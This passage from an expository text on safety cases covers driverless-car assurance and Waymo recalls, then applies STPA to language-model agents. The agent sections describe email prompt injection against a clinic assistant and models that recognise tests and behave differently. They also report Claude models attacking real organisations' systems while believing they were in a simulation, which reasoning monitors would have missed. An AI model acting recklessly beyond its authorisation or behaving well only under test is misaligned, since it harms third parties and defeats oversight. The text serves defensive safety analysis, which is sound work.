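| Doubt about | Defeater for the example car | How the team could investigate |
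|---|---|---|
| Context | Emergency conflicts are three times as common as the team assumed | Count them with roadside cameras |
| Evidence | Annotators overlooked pedestrians, so the log has too few misses | Have a second group label a sample |
| Evidence | The recordings show few people after dark | Compare them with pedestrian counts by hour |
| Inference | People the detector misses on the street are harder for radar than the track dummies | Stage harder trials |

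Burton and Herd also borrow a scale of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. The first level is chance, such as whether a pedestrian steps out on a given trip. The second comes from the limits of a sample, and engineers can express it as a confidence interval. The third is uncertainty about whether the evidence is complete and relevant. Unknown scenarios belong to the fourth level, where people don't know enough about how the system and its surroundings work for numbers to be reliable.

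More testing mainly reduces uncertainty at the second level. If the radar brake worked in all of 300 track trials instead of all of 30, the team could claim with 95% confidence that it works for at least 99% of such dummies instead of at least 90%. The trials would still provide no information about how it responds to a child beside a parked lorry. Burton and Herd conclude that a safety case for a learned component needs both quantitative evidence and qualitative argument, and that its authors must keep refining it after launch.

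Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby made defeaters central to a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which the Adelard templates draw on. People writing a safety case should keep working on it until they can justify believing that no remaining doubt would change the decision to put the system into use. They should also record the doubts they could not remove and explain why they accept them. As far as possible, each claim should follow logically from the claims below it, so that any gap appears as an explicit assumption.

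In Assurance 2.0, evidence counts only to the extent that it helps distinguish a true claim from a false one. Suppose reviewers approve 95% of good hazard analyses and 90% of poor ones. Approval is then only 1.06 times as likely for a good analysis as for a poor one, so it is very weak evidence that an analysis is good. Now suppose a radar braking system is tested in five independent trials. A system that detects 95% of pedestrians would pass all five 77% of the time, while one that detects 70% would do so 17% of the time. Passing is more than four times as likely for the better system, so even five trials provide much stronger evidence than the review.

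People struggle to find flaws in an argument they wrote themselves. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates. They also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. The example car's team could give its case to two engineers from another company and ask them to argue that the car will kill more pedestrians than the target allows.

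### Working through one defeater

Suppose one of those engineers asks about the 30 track trials, which used adult dummies in dark coats, standing in the open in front of a dark wall. The engineer points out that on real streets the detector probably also misses children beside parked lorries, and that the radar may lose the children's weak echoes. This undercuts Goal 4. The radar brake worked in all 30 trials, but the trials no longer support a claim about everyone the detector misses.

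The team first finds out how common such cases are. Its recordings of everyday traffic contain 300 pedestrians whom the detector missed for at least five frames, and parked vehicles partly hid 100 of them. It then stages 20 trials with a child dummy beside a parked lorry, and the radar brake works in only 12. Even if it catches everybody else, it catches only 87% overall:

2/3 × 100% + 1/3 × 60% = 87%

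Goal 4 is therefore probably false. If the detector misses 12 pedestrians in 10,000 conflicts, the radar brake would also miss about 1.6 of them, which is more than Goal 2's limit of 1.2.

The team decides that the car will drive at 30 km/h beside parked vehicles. Based on the earlier figures, this reduces the chance that a miss kills someone from 10% to 2%. Because the chance of death now varies between misses at different speeds, the team rewrites Goal 2 as a limit on deaths. The old limit of 1.2 misses per 10,000 conflicts, each with a 10% chance of death, is equivalent to 0.12 deaths per 10,000 conflicts.

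| Where the detector misses someone | Detector misses | Radar brake also misses | Chance of death | Deaths per 10,000 conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 8 | 0.8 | 10% | 0.080 |
| Beside parked vehicles | 4 | 1.6 | 2% | 0.032 |
| Total | 12 | 2.4 | | 0.112 |

The new total is just below the limit. But 12 successes in 20 trials are also compatible with a true success rate of 40%, which would raise the total to 0.128. The team therefore can't close the defeater until it has run more trials or lowered the speed further. The team must also add a new goal, that the car reliably recognises parked vehicles and slows down, with its own evidence and defeaters.

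### Criticisms of safety cases

Leveson objects to the basic purpose of a safety case. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will show confirmation bias, looking for evidence that supports this conclusion and discounting evidence against it. She wants engineers to try to prove the system unsafe instead, as they do in hazard analysis.

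Supporters of Assurance 2.0 can reply that defeaters make this search part of the case, but this is convincing only if somebody has a reason to search hard. In the example, the team had been satisfied with its 30 trials, and it was an outsider who raised the doubt about parked lorries. A team that writes its own defeaters can fill the list with doubts it already knows how to answer. A reviewer can ask what the team changed because of its defeaters, as with a hazard analysis.

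In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 published proposals for calculating how confident a reader should be in a safety case. By altering the examples the inventors had used, they found that all 12 could produce implausible results. The inventors had usually supported their formulas with an example that gave a sensible answer, rather than testing them in experiments or on past projects.

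Two simple formulas show how this can happen. If a team multiplies its confidence in each claim, ten claims at 95% give 60%. If it merges them into two broader claims, also at 95%, the result rises to 90%, although the team has learned nothing new about the car. If the team averages its confidence instead, 99% for nine hazards and 10% for a tenth also give 90%, even though the car probably has a dangerous flaw.

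Burton and Herd agree that such scores depend on subjective values. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues regard methods for calculating confidence as a research topic and expect many teams to rely on qualitative judgement. This objection applies when somebody combines the statistical limit on missed pedestrians with a guess about the quality of a review and presents the result as the probability that the car is safe. It does not apply to the limit alone, which comes from counted events.

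The third criticism is that safety cases turn into paperwork. The standard example is the RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case should have identified this danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They left about 40% of the hazards open, and the independent adviser failed to check the work properly.

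Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter and clearer, have people who know the aircraft write them, and rename them "risk cases". This is a reasonable response to poor practice, but it is harder to follow for a driverless car, because Adelard's templates alone fill 135 pages before anyone adds details of a particular vehicle. The example car's team can keep its main argument to a few pages and put the rest in appendices. It should also avoid the assumption made in the Nimrod safety case, since millions of miles without a death would not show that the list of hazards is complete.

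### Checking the claims after launch

Cities, pedestrians and software all change after a team finishes its safety case. UL 4600 therefore calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that test whether particular claims in the case are still true. Ordinary performance figures, such as the average waiting time for a ride, don't test these claims. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is false or has lost its support, even if nobody has been harmed.

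| Claim | Indicator and threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misses at most 12 pedestrians in 10,000 conflicts | Three emergency stops in a quarter that only the radar brake triggered | Limit all cars to 30 km/h and investigate |
| Car registers pedestrians early enough to stop | Average detection distance falls by 3 metres in a month | Withdraw the latest update |
| Emergency conflicts occur once per 10,000 miles | Roadside cameras record twice as many | Recalculate the allowed miss rate |
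| Car never moves with someone underneath | One occurrence | Suspend the service |

Some indicators react slowly. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph cover 5.5 million miles in a quarter and meet about 550 emergency conflicts. If the detector is exactly at its limit and the radar brake catches nine in ten of its misses, the radar brake will stop a car after a miss about 0.6 times a quarter on average. Three or more of these stops would occur by chance in only about 2% of quarters, so a threshold of three causes few false alarms. But if an update made the detector five times worse, the indicator would have only a 57% chance of reaching three in the next quarter. Detection distance reacts much faster, because the same cars have about 25,000 everyday encounters with pedestrians in a quarter.

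Because the car's own log omits pedestrians it never detected, the team also needs other sources, such as complaints, police reports and roadside cameras.

After each incident, the team should identify the safety-case claim that the incident contradicts and check whether the hazard and its cause are already in the hazard log, the running list of hazards, causes and safety measures. If the hazard is listed but the cause is not, the team must add a safety measure and look for similar causes. If the hazard itself is missing, the team must also question its claim that few dangerous scenarios remain undiscovered.

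Before launch, when nobody is under pressure to keep the cars running, the team should agree on what would trigger a suspension of service. A partial restriction is sometimes enough. In 2026, Waymo recalled robotaxis that could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it was developing a permanent remedy.

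### The school bus recall

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 robotaxis because the cars could drive past stopped school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while a school bus displays its visual stop signals, so a safety case for a robotaxi there needs a claim that the car will do so.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, describes the cause. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no known problem of this kind until Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car moved off. Tests of the prediction method alone could easily have missed this, because the danger arose from how the older feature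 used the predictions.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring detected the event, and in October its engineers traced a rising number of such events to the new software. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and had installed it on every car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so they would have driven roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

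Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour, so crash statistics would not have revealed the problem. An indicator tied to the claim about school buses could have triggered a response after the first few events. In early December, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on a recall. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*, the company said the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Even if true, that would not show that the cars obey the law.

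According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 violations. Five occurred after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. These five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 is more informative, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it.

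An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody crashed. The hazard was the same as in the recall, but this time a person's wrong answer caused it. Evidence that the planner now prioritized staying stopped could not by itself support the claim about the whole service, which also depended on the remote assistant.

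In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the reported violations occurred after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not yet determined what caused these later violations, so they do not yet show that the original defect remained.

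### When a fix does not hold

Waymo's cars also repeatedly entered construction zones on freeways. In April 2026, they drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix six times (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

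Less than five months later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo emphasised that the events on Highway 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway driving in its other markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the ban would last until Waymo corrected the problems.

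Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. They concerned closed freeway lanes and police hand signals and covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

A repeat incident after a fix damages the safety case more than the first incident did. It contradicts the claim about construction zones and casts doubt on the claim that the company can find and remove the causes of its incidents, on which every other fix depends. The example car's team should therefore set conditions for returning to service as well as for suspending it. For example, it could require the car to pass recreations of every past incident and variations that the developers have not seen, and then have an outside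 assessor look for causes the fix does not cover.

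## Language-model agents as the system under analysis

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and acts through tools such as email, a file store or a web browser. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans and may call a tool, and the tool's result goes back to the model for the next round. The example car works in a similar loop, but its planner is conventional code rather than a language model.

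### What carries over and what does not

Much of the earlier analysis also applies to language-model agents. Hazards are properties of the whole system, and a controller can act on a false belief. Losses can also occur when no component has failed. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of an agent that correctly books a hotel and a cab but sends the traveller to an unsafe neighbourhood late at night.

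Operating limits are harder to carry over to language-model agents. The car's team could exclude snow from the operating conditions because the car can detect it, but an agent that accepts any request and reads any document has no comparable boundary.

An agent's actions are also harder to list. A brake command is a number, and engineers can test the whole range, but an email can contain any text. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) describes an agent's possible actions as indefinite in number, which makes prediction and testing harder. Some actions are also irreversible. A filter can hold back a harmful sentence, but it can't undo an email the agent has already sent, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out.

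The team could set a limit on misses for the car's detector because it has one task, but a general-purpose model has many. The company using such a model often doesn't control it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a vendor may update the model without notice, so the safety evidence may apply to a version no longer in use.

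Attackers will deliberately try to make an agent fail, for instance by hiding instructions in an email it will read, whereas pedestrians rarely try to defeat the example car. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that an attack that would only make a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent take irreversible action. If a filter stops 99% of such attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and a better chance if they learn from each failure.

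A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. If it does, a thousand trials without a failure bound the failure rate only in situations that the model identifies as tests, so the 3/n rule provides little information about the failure rate in real use.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* sets aside three classical methods because HAZOP needs a clear design intent, FMEA examines components one at a time, and a fault tree needs an identifiable triggering event. The objection to fault trees is sound for now, if only because nobody has reliable failure rates to enter. The objection to HAZOP seems too strong, because analysts could compare an agent's summary of a mailbox with the emails in it, just as they can compare a car's world model with the street.

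### An STPA for a clinic's assistant

Suppose a secretary at a hospital clinic uses a language-model assistant that can read her email, search patients' files and send email. The losses to prevent are a patient's private information reaching the wrong person and a patient going without treatment. The secretary instructs the assistant, the assistant commands the mail program, and the assistant receives feedback through incoming emails and the contents of files. The control action to analyse is "email test results to the patient's doctor".

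| Form | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | Assistant does not email an urgent result to the doctor who has to act on it |
| Given | Assistant emails a result to someone with no right to see it |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Assistant emails a result before the laboratory has corrected it |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | Assistant keeps emailing results to a doctor after the patient has changed practice |

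Two loss scenarios could explain why a result goes to someone with no right to see it. The first can happen without an attacker: somebody has scanned two patients' results into a single file, and the assistant goes by the file name, so its process model contains only one patient. In the second, an attacker sends an email containing an instruction to send recent results to an outside address. The assistant treats the instruction as coming from the secretary, so its process model is wrong about who is in charge.

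Instructing the model never to send results to strangers is weak protection. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) attributes the failures in its experiments to the control loop. A model can write that an action would break the rules and then call the tool anyway, because nothing in the loop connects the statement to the call.

The team therefore writes a requirement for a gateway, conventional code that every email from the assistant must pass through: "The gateway sends a patient's data only to addresses on that patient's record." The gateway is a safety monitor, like the car's radar brake, and it works whether or not the model is correct.

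The gateway must also catch results that the assistant copies into the text of an email. Doshi and colleagues would do this with information flow control, in which data carries a label and anything derived from it gets a label at least as strict. Because everything the assistant has read can influence what it writes, an email written after it has read ten patients' files would carry all ten labels, and the gateway would block it unless the doctor treated all ten patients. The assistant could avoid this by starting a new session for each patient.

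This requirement stops the attacker's email unless the attacker can also change the patient's record. It doesn't stop the file with two patients' results if the label names only one of them.

### Rules that software can enforce

In Doshi and colleagues' example, an assistant manages a user's calendar. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and, without having been attacked, reveals the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues.

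To find such hazards, they list everyone the agent affects and what each person values, and treat the opposite of each value as a possible loss. They then turn the resulting requirements into rules that software can check at every tool call. The rules fall into four types, shown here for the clinic.

| Type | Rule for the clinic's assistant |
|---|---|
| Block | No patient data to an address that is not on the patient's record |
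| Require | An email to the patient's doctor within an hour of every urgent result |
| Allow | Routine results to the doctor on the record |
| Confirm | Secretary decides if a file's label is missing or uncertain |

These rules can conflict. If a doctor has moved and the record is out of date, one rule blocks the email that another requires, so the gateway has to alert the secretary. Confirmation works only if it is rare, because people who have to approve everything stop paying attention. If the assistant sends 200 emails a day and the secretary confirms only the 2% with uncertain labels, she or he has four decisions to make instead of 200.

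Doshi and colleagues tested the idea only on a formal model of the calendar assistant, using Alloy, a tool that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks in the model without the rules but none once the rules were added, and the assistant could still reschedule events and notify people. This is good evidence that the rules are logically sound, but the software to intercept real tool calls had not yet been built. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, which Doshi and colleagues want tool suppliers to provide.

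They think precise safety requirements are difficult to write for a general-purpose agent, so they limit the approach to agents with a specific task, which in effect gives each agent an operational design domain.

### When people are the controllers

In the clinic example, the assistant is a controller. Other analysts have applied STPA one level higher, where people are the AI's controllers. These analysts are concerned with loss of control, which happens when people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop what an AI does in time to prevent serious harm.

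*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of prompts to help analysts find causes. It considers a simple control structure, with human controllers in charge of one system that contains an AI. In some of its loss scenarios, the human controller has a wrong process model. For example, the controller may underestimate what the AI can do, or trust test results from an AI that behaves well only when it recognises a test. In other scenarios, the controller knows what to do but doesn't do it. A company may see that it should switch a system off but depend on it too much to do so, or it may relax its precautions after a lucky period without accidents.

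They tried the table on one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency whose agent searches chats for bomb threats. They found it easy to use, and many of its rows applied. But they had written the prompts themselves and did not compare them with another method. They also cite a 2025 study in which Simon Mylius applied STPA to an AI coding agent and found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss.

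*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company that already has logging, code review and restricted permissions. The analysis found that a shutdown order could come too late even if no component had failed, because a warning was waiting in a queue or the decision needed approval. According to the paper, a 30-minute delay in monitoring may also be too long. An agent that makes a change every 20 seconds would make 90 changes in that time.

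The researchers used two other methods. They searched published safety policies for missing controllers, and found a controller with the authority to expand an agent's use but none with the authority to reduce it. They also used FRAM, the method for studying ordinary variation, to look at how safeguards could weaken without any of them failing. Staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each change is reasonable but reduces the margin of safety. A new model can immediately create a gap in monitoring, because staff set up the monitoring for the old one.

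The researchers worked from public documents and could not confirm that any of this happens in practice. They used a language model to draft loss scenarios, and they expect other analysts would produce different results. A developer could check the shutdown finding fairly easily by measuring the time from warning to shutdown and comparing it with what an agent can do in that time.

### Models told they were in a simulation

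In 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed incidents that involved wrong process models. Its Claude models had been told, during cybersecurity exercises, that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described three incidents, and the company later found a fourth.

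At first, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. On that account, false information led to a false belief, and correct information would have prevented the harm. In September, Anthropic revised this explanation and said it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. The models had considerable evidence that the internet was real, but their reasoning was biased towards dismissing that evidence. They were also reckless, meaning they were willing to cause harm to complete the task.

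Anthropic's researchers reran the models from points in the original transcripts with different evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A wrong process model therefore explains much of Opus 4.7's behaviour.

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Stronger hints that its surroundings were real had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its false belief is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause. In STPA terms, the way it chose actions was also unsafe, since it sometimes reasoned that its next step would work whether or not it was in a simulation.

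These causes need different remedies. Clearer instructions about authorisation would probably help more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Isolation does not depend on the agent's process model. The people running the exercises also had a wrong process model, because they thought the environment was isolated. They could have corrected it by checking whether the environment could reach an outside address.

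A monitor can also repeat the error of the model it checks, which is another case of dependent errors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to the same false conclusion, that the environment was simulated. A monitor that checks where a command is going, without relying on the model's account, would be less likely to fail this way.

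Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. When the company later recreated an exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A safety case could not use 30% as the failure rate on real systems, because the newer models caused harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. This test can't show whether they are reckless or would be harmless outside simulations.

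### What a safety case can rest on

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases, most of them about AI. The usual safety case is a claim that the system is safe within certain limits, supported by test results. Many studies claim that a system is no worse than an existing one without establishing how safe the existing one is. At most 10% of the studies link their claims to monitoring after launch, which is a serious gap if the model can change without notice.

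The review distinguishes limits that engineers impose from outside, such as blocking access to a tool, from limits that depend on the model's own behaviour, such as refusing a request. The clinic could use both.

| Claim | Evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway blocks patient data to addresses not on the record | Code inspection and tests | Labels may be wrong |
| Assistant cannot reach the web | Regular attempts to connect | Somebody may change the settings between checks |
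| Model ignores instructions hidden in emails | Trials with simulated attacks | Attackers adapt, and the model may recognise the trials |
| Assistant sends no more results to the wrong person than the secretary did | Comparison of two samples | Nobody knows whether her error rate was acceptable |

The first two claims provide the strongest support because engineers can check them without predicting what the model will do. The third is still worth testing, since a model that ignores hidden instructions leaves less for the gateway to block, but the case should not depend on it.

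Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, show where such claims fit in a complete safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The York group's top-level argument is ethical and covers who benefits and who bears the risk. An argument about the whole system, including the gateway and the secretary, sits below it and rests on arguments about the models. These follow one pattern for models trained for a specific purpose and another for general-purpose models. For each dangerous capability, the general-purpose pattern includes an argument either that the model lacks it or that controls reduce the risk. The York group acknowledges that arguments of this type are at an early stage and calls for case studies on real systems.

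In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for the most advanced models for relying mainly on tests at release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and that testing is only one step. They want similar evidence from AI development, such as changes to training that limit a model's ability to help with weapons. Such evidence is especially valuable if a model can recognise tests, because a record of what developers did doesn't depend on how the model behaves during them.

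### Safe as a model or safe for a use

Some researchers write safety cases for a model as a whole. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, lists 16 arguments that a developer could use and rates them on how practical they are, how much confidence they could provide and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. The best reason to assess the model as a whole is that some dangers hardly depend on where it is used. If a model can't give useful help with a biological weapon, it can't do so in a clinic or a bank either, and its developer can test this once for thousands of customers.

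Habli and colleagues reply that safety depends on context. Even knowledge about biological weapons causes harm only if it reaches someone with hostile intentions and the means to use it. They accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting. They say developers should show with high confidence that a model doesn't behave in these ways, but that judging whether it is safe should wait until somebody has defined its use.

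A safety case for a whole model can also leave out ordinary harm. Feakins and colleagues note that Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model could stay below that threshold and still regularly send patients' results to strangers. Feakins and colleagues also point out that if a model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity appears infinite. They suggest using the ALARP test of grossly disproportionate cost, but this doesn't solve the problem because no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm.

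The York view is more convincing on the term "acceptably safe". If a model chooses the wrong recipient once in 10,000 emails, the clinic, at 200 emails a day, would see this error about every 50 days, and the gateway would have to catch it. In an office where the model only drafts emails and a person addresses them, the same error rate would be harmless. No single acceptance criterion for the model could cover both uses. A developer can still make narrower claims, such as that the model lacks a particular dangerous capability, and the clinic can use them as evidence in its own safety case. The clinic would have to check that these claims still hold each time the vendor changes the model.
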